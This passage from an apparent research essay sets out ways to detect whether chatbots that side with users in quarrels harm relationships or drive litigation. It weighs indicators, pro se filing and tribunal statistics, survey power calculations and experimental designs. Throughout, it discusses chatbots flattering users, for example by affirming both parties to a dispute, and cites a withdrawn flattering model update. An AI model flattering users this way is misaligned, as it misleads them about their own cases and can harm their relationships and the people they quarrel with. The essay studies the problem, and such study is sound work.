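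| Indicator | Early? | Specific to affirmation? | Normal variation known? | Open to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation rates in deployed models | Yes | Yes | Easy to measure | For test messages, not real chats |
| Share of chats about conflicts | Yes | No | Barely | Only if companies publish it |
| Repair intentions in repeated surveys | Fairly | Partly | Not yet | Yes, at a high cost |
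| Feeling thermometers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complaints and claims | No | No | In some courts | Mostly |
| Settlement rates | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Separations | No | No | Yes | Yes, for divorces |
| Political violence | No | No | Poorly | Yes |

The indicators near the top change early but don't measure harm, while those near the bottom measure harm but change late and have many other causes.

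Affirmation rates meet the four criteria best. An auditor could send each side of a few hundred invented quarrels to the main chatbots every day and track how often a chatbot tells both people they are right. Repeating the test on an unchanged model would show how much this rate varies by chance. Daily testing matters because a weekly test could have missed the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within a week.

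The share of chats about conflicts shows how many people a given affirmation rate affects. If a company halves the rate but its users ask about three times as many quarrels, the number of affirming replies still rises by half. Surveys are a rough substitute for company data. Cheng and colleagues cite polls in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI, and nearly a third of US teenagers had talked to AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". These figures don't show how often people did this or whether they were quarrelling with anyone.

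Feeling thermometers have a long history but would miss most private quarrels. Divorce figures exclude flatmates, siblings and unmarried couples, and they depend on the law as well as on how couples get on. England and Wales changed their divorce process in April 2022, less than eight months before ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after comparison there would mix the effect of the legal change with any effect of AI.

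Political violence is too rare to give an early warning. Suppose a country has 20 politically motivated attacks a year and chatbots raise the number by 10%. Even if the attacks were independent, researchers would need about 80 years of records before the change and another 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

Complaints and claims are the only indicator on the list that has clearly changed. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted civil cases in US federal courts in which at least one side had no lawyer, excluding cases brought by prisoners.

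| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 2005–2022 | 23,210 | About 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a further 29,323 for 2026 up to May. In employment cases alone, a law firm that represents employers found a 49% increase in self-represented lawsuits in 2025, according to Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

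AI probably contributed a good deal to the rise in self-represented cases. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers and too few by people representing themselves. Self-represented cases also rose in nearly every state, which makes a local cause unlikely. Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown causation, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no comparison group.

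The self-represented share of cases is a slow indicator. ChatGPT came out in the first quarter of fiscal year 2023, but the share did not rise until 2024.

### Claims and complaints at work

Britain's employment tribunals, which decide disputes between workers and employers, received 14,000 claims from individual workers between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to the government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). They closed 6,100, leaving 70,000 open. Acas, a public body that tries to settle such disputes before they reach a tribunal, handled over 150,000 notifications in 2025–26, up 27%.

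Judges are less certain than journalists that AI caused the rise in employment tribunal claims. Scottish Legal News ran the headline *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*, but Barry Clarke, president of the employment tribunals in England and Wales, told a meeting in March 2026 that the rise had no obvious explanation. Clarke said judges thought AI might be making claims more complex, but called this anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). Justice minister Levitt told Parliament the same month that the government had made no formal assessment of AI's effect on the number of cases (*Employment Tribunals Service*, 2026).

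The Administrative Court, a British court that reviews decisions by public bodies, received about 5,500 claims in a year, up from just under 4,000. Its *Admin Court User Group Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the court suspects people without lawyers are filing claims with the help of AI. The people who suspect this read the claims, but their suspicion is unconfirmed.

Reports from elsewhere point the same way but are weaker evidence:

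- Nearly three-quarters of European business leaders said they were seeing more AI-assisted complaints, grievances or legal claims from employees, according to Colletta (2026), in *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise*.
- In a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, 33% of UK employers who had seen more disputes over bullying, harassment or discrimination named AI-prepared complaints as one cause, according to Actuarial Post's *1 in 3 employers link AI to rising workplace disputes*.
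- An employment lawyer in Ireland said AI might be adding to a rise in complaints to the country's Workplace Relations Commission, in The Irish Times' *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims* (2026).
- In Australia, Gupta (2026), in *Why Fair Work claims are surging*, reports a similar view from Peninsula, a firm that advises employers.

Employers can't see who used a chatbot and may assume that any long, well-organized complaint came from one. Some of the firms quoted also sell help with disputes.

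Tribunal claims can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to chatbots. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* shows that benefits appeals rose by 55% in a year while immigration appeals fell by 21%. Both depend on how many decisions the government makes, so appeals per decision would be a better measure than total appeals.

Changes in employment law will soon make it hard to separate any effect of AI on the British figures from the effects of the new rules. The courts service expected new workers' rights to increase tribunal claims by 20%, with the first effects in the last quarter of 2026, according to the Employment Tribunals' *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2025). The government also planned to double the time limit for most claims to six months from October 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Employment and pensions*. These changes can't easily explain the rise up to June 2026.

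### Cheaper claims or surer claimants

Even if AI caused most of the increase, affirmation might have had little to do with it. A chatbot can convince people that they are right, but it can also make a claim easier to write without changing what anyone thinks of their case.

Suppose preparing a small claim costs €500 in fees and lost time. Maya has a 90% chance of recovering the €400 that Jonas owes her. On average she would get back €360, so she drops the claim. If a chatbot cuts the cost to €50, she files a good claim without being any more confident than before.

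Jonas wants €1,000 from Maya for his sheets and his distress. His real chance of winning is 4%, so the claim is worth €40 on average, and he shouldn't file even at the lower price. But if a chatbot persuades him that his chance is 60%, the claim will seem worth €600, and he would file even at the old price.

Lower costs therefore bring in some strong claims that were too small to pursue, along with some weak ones. Overconfidence brings in mainly weak ones. Court data could help to separate the two:

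| Data | If claims are only cheaper | If claimants are also surer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Could rise or fall | Falls |
| Share of claims without merit | Could rise or fall | Rises |
| Settlement rate | Could fall, since a trial costs less | Falls |
| Refused offers that were better than the final award | Little change | Rise |
| Money demanded compared with money awarded | Little change | Rises |
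| Claims brought through lawyers | Flat or lower | Could rise |

Refused offers and exaggerated demands are more specific signs of overconfidence than success rates and settlement rates, which could also fall for other reasons.

So far, easier filing explains the American evidence better than growing confidence does. The increase is concentrated in cases such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes, where writing the first document is a large part of the work, and is almost absent from patent and securities cases. The number of cases in which both sides had lawyers hardly changed. If people were mainly becoming surer of themselves, more of them should also have hired lawyers, though lawyers do turn away weak cases.

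Shah and Levy also found little change in outcomes. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 20% to 23% and dismissals by a judge from about 60% to 63%. We would expect settlements to fall if claimants had hardened. But the cases people fight hardest take longer than 180 days, so this measure would miss many of them.

A second study found signs of weaker claims. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared complaints whose style resembled AI writing with other complaints from the same period. The AI-like complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the rest. They were also more likely to come from people filing for the first time in the sample (79.4% against 70.2%), so habitual litigants weren't their main source.

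The two studies make different comparisons, so both can be right. The gap in dismissals may also be smaller than it appears. The study could count only cases that had ended, and AI-style complaints became more common over time, so the flagged cases were probably newer on average. New cases that have already ended are disproportionately ones that a judge dismissed quickly. Comparing complaints filed in the same month and followed for the same length of time would fix this.

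Success rates are a poor indicator in these courts because self-represented people rarely win. They lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, so their success rate could not fall much further. In Cohen-Sasson's main comparison, only 47 of the flagged cases had a clear judgment for one side, and plaintiffs won three of them (6.4%).

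The success rate of British benefit appeals has much more room to fall, since claimants win 60% of those that reach a hearing. That rate didn't change in the year when appeals rose by 55%, but we can learn almost nothing from that yet about whether the newer appeals are as good as the older ones. The average appeal took 37 weeks to close, so most of those the tribunal decided between April and June 2026 must have arrived before the rise. Employment tribunals are even slower. In October 2025, the London South region was already scheduling its longest hearings for early 2029.

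Settlement figures arrive sooner but are easy to misread. According to Acas' *Statistical bulletin*, 68% of the notifications from the last three months of 2025 did not go on to a tribunal, slightly more than in the previous quarter. This does not necessarily mean that claimants were more willing to compromise, because Acas had settled only 3,624 of these cases and counted about 24,700 more as claims that people avoided making. Some of those workers may have been satisfied, while others may have given up. If a chatbot makes it easy to send a notification while angry, more people will send one and then let it drop.

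The best British hint of overconfidence is Clarke's mention, at the October 2025 meeting, of "inflated schedules of loss" as a possible consequence of AI use by people without lawyers. A schedule of loss lists the money a claimant wants and why. Comparing these schedules with what tribunals award would be a good test, but the government has suspended its annual figures on compensation, costs and who had a lawyer while it moves to a new case system. These are some of the most useful figures for telling the two causes apart.

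Asking people would be more direct. According to Levitt's answer, some potential claimants reportedly use AI to judge how strong their case is, and others to help write it. Researchers could ask new claimants which of these they did and how likely they think they are to win, then compare their guesses with the results. The British government could include these questions in its survey of people involved in tribunal claims, which was last run in 2018 and, as of October 2025, was about to begin a new round.

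### Why averages warn late

Few quarrels reach court, so a survey asking people whether they intend to repair the relationship could detect a change that court claims would miss. Researchers could ask a new sample of people every few months about their latest quarrel, using the same scale as Cheng and colleagues.

The difficulty is the size of the expected change. If people take 10% of their quarrels to an affirming chatbot, average repair intention falls by only about 0.05 points on the seven-point scale, by the rough calculation that spread Cheng's result over all quarrels. The number of people needed in each survey wave is approximately:

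people per wave = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD ÷ shift)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. If the standard deviation is 1.7, a shift of 0.05 is about 0.03 standard deviations, and each wave needs about 18,100 people. The published results of Cheng's study of real quarrels imply a standard deviation closer to 1.9 for repair intention, which would raise the required number to about 22,600.

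Most opinion polls survey about 1,000 people. Comparing two polls of that size could reliably detect a shift of about 0.21 points or more. By the same reasoning, polls would detect an effect only once people were taking more than 40% of their quarrels to an affirming chatbot, and by then the habit would be hard to undo.

A bigger sample would reduce random error but not the effects of survey timing. People may be less forgiving just after spending Christmas with relatives, or in the month before an election, and either could easily move the average by 0.05 points. With 18,100 people in each wave, researchers would detect that shift too and might attribute it to chatbots.

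Comparing people within one survey takes far fewer participants. If one person in ten had discussed their quarrel with a chatbot, a sample of about 1,050 would be enough to detect the full 0.49-point difference that Cheng's team found between affirming and critical chatbots. But the two groups would also differ for other reasons, because people probably ask a chatbot about their worst quarrels and may have nobody else to ask.

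### Comparisons that could work sooner

A *natural experiment* is an event that changes some people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A sudden model update can serve as one, as with the release and withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o. If affirmation affects quarrels within days, a daily survey at the time should have shown fewer people intending to make up after a quarrel from the Friday of the release, with a recovery by the middle of the next week. Other causes of such a change rarely start and stop on the same dates.

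Five days is also too little time for people to give up on their friends. Any lasting damage would remain after the update was removed, so the second half of the test would appear to fail. Other news can interfere too. Wang and colleagues found that Reddit comments moved to the right about three weeks after ChatGPT's launch. They think the likely cause was a congressional committee's decision to refer Donald Trump for prosecution. Several updates, spread over different months, would be better evidence than one.

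Staggered releases offer a control group. Companies often give a new feature to some countries or paying subscribers first. If memory makes chatbots more affirming, repair intentions should fall first where memory arrives first:

effect = change where memory arrived early − change where it hadn't yet arrived

Suppose average repair intention falls from 4.60 to 4.52 in the early countries and from 4.60 to 4.57 in the others. The shared 0.03-point fall might be seasonal, and the remaining 0.05 would be the estimated effect of memory. Comparing two changes is noisier than comparing two averages, so each group would need about 36,000 people per wave. The estimate would also be wrong if repair intention was already changing differently in the early countries. Memory also affects things other than affirmation, since it makes a chatbot more useful and may lead people to use it more.

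Researchers can also compare groups that adopted chatbots at different speeds, such as towns, age groups or occupations. They can do this without help from companies, using existing records such as those of small claims courts. But groups that adopt chatbots quickly are usually younger and more educated, and their quarrels may have been changing anyway. Slow adopters can also be affected indirectly. If using a chatbot makes Maya unwilling to apologize, this affects Jonas even if he doesn't use one, so comparing the two would understate the effect.

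The most reliable method is to randomize settings inside the product. A company could give some users a version that is less quick to take their side, keep the ordinary version for everyone else, and ask both groups about their quarrels three months later. Two groups of 18,100 would together be about one in every 33,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Even if only 5% of those invited answered the survey, the company would need to invite fewer than a million people.

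Even if a company randomly assigns people a more or less affirming version of its assistant, the experiment can fail in less obvious ways. People who dislike the less affirming version may switch to a rival, and those who answer a survey about quarrels may not be typical. Ratings inside the chat would show which version people liked, but not whether they made up after a quarrel. If the company assigned versions person by person, the experiment would include few quarrels in which both sides had the same version. Assigning versions by town would solve that problem, but the company would need many towns because people in the same town have so much else in common.

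Experiments that change how much a chatbot flatters its users also raise the question of consent. Making it less flattering for some users is easier to justify than making it more so, but the experiments on social media feeds suggest that removing something may not have an effect equal and opposite to adding it.

### What only the companies can see

Outsiders can test a chatbot with invented quarrels, but they can't see how it answers real ones. Only the company knows which model, instructions and memory settings a person had on a given day. The company can also see whether someone keeps returning to the same quarrel, and whether the replies become more one-sided over time. If two flatmates complain about each other to the same chatbot, the company may have both sides of the quarrel, though matching their accounts would be a serious invasion of privacy.

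People can donate their chats to researchers, but those with the most embarrassing quarrels are the least likely to volunteer. Company reports cover far more people, and Anthropic's count of sycophantic relationship advice shows that a company can publish such a rate without revealing anyone's conversations. A single figure is of limited use as a warning because outsiders don't know how much the rate normally varies. Quarterly figures would show this if the company kept its definitions fixed. Each time the company changed the model that rates conversations, it could also re-rate the same set of old ones to measure how much the new model changed the scores.

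Companies have an interest in how such results look. The 2020 election research was done under an agreement that did not let Meta block the results. A similar agreement could let outside researchers choose the questions and settings in advance while the company kept the conversations on its own computers.

A company could provide some of the most useful information without disclosing anything private, by publishing the exact dates on which it changed a default model, its standing instructions or its memory features in each country. Researchers who already run daily or weekly surveys could then check whether their results changed on those dates.
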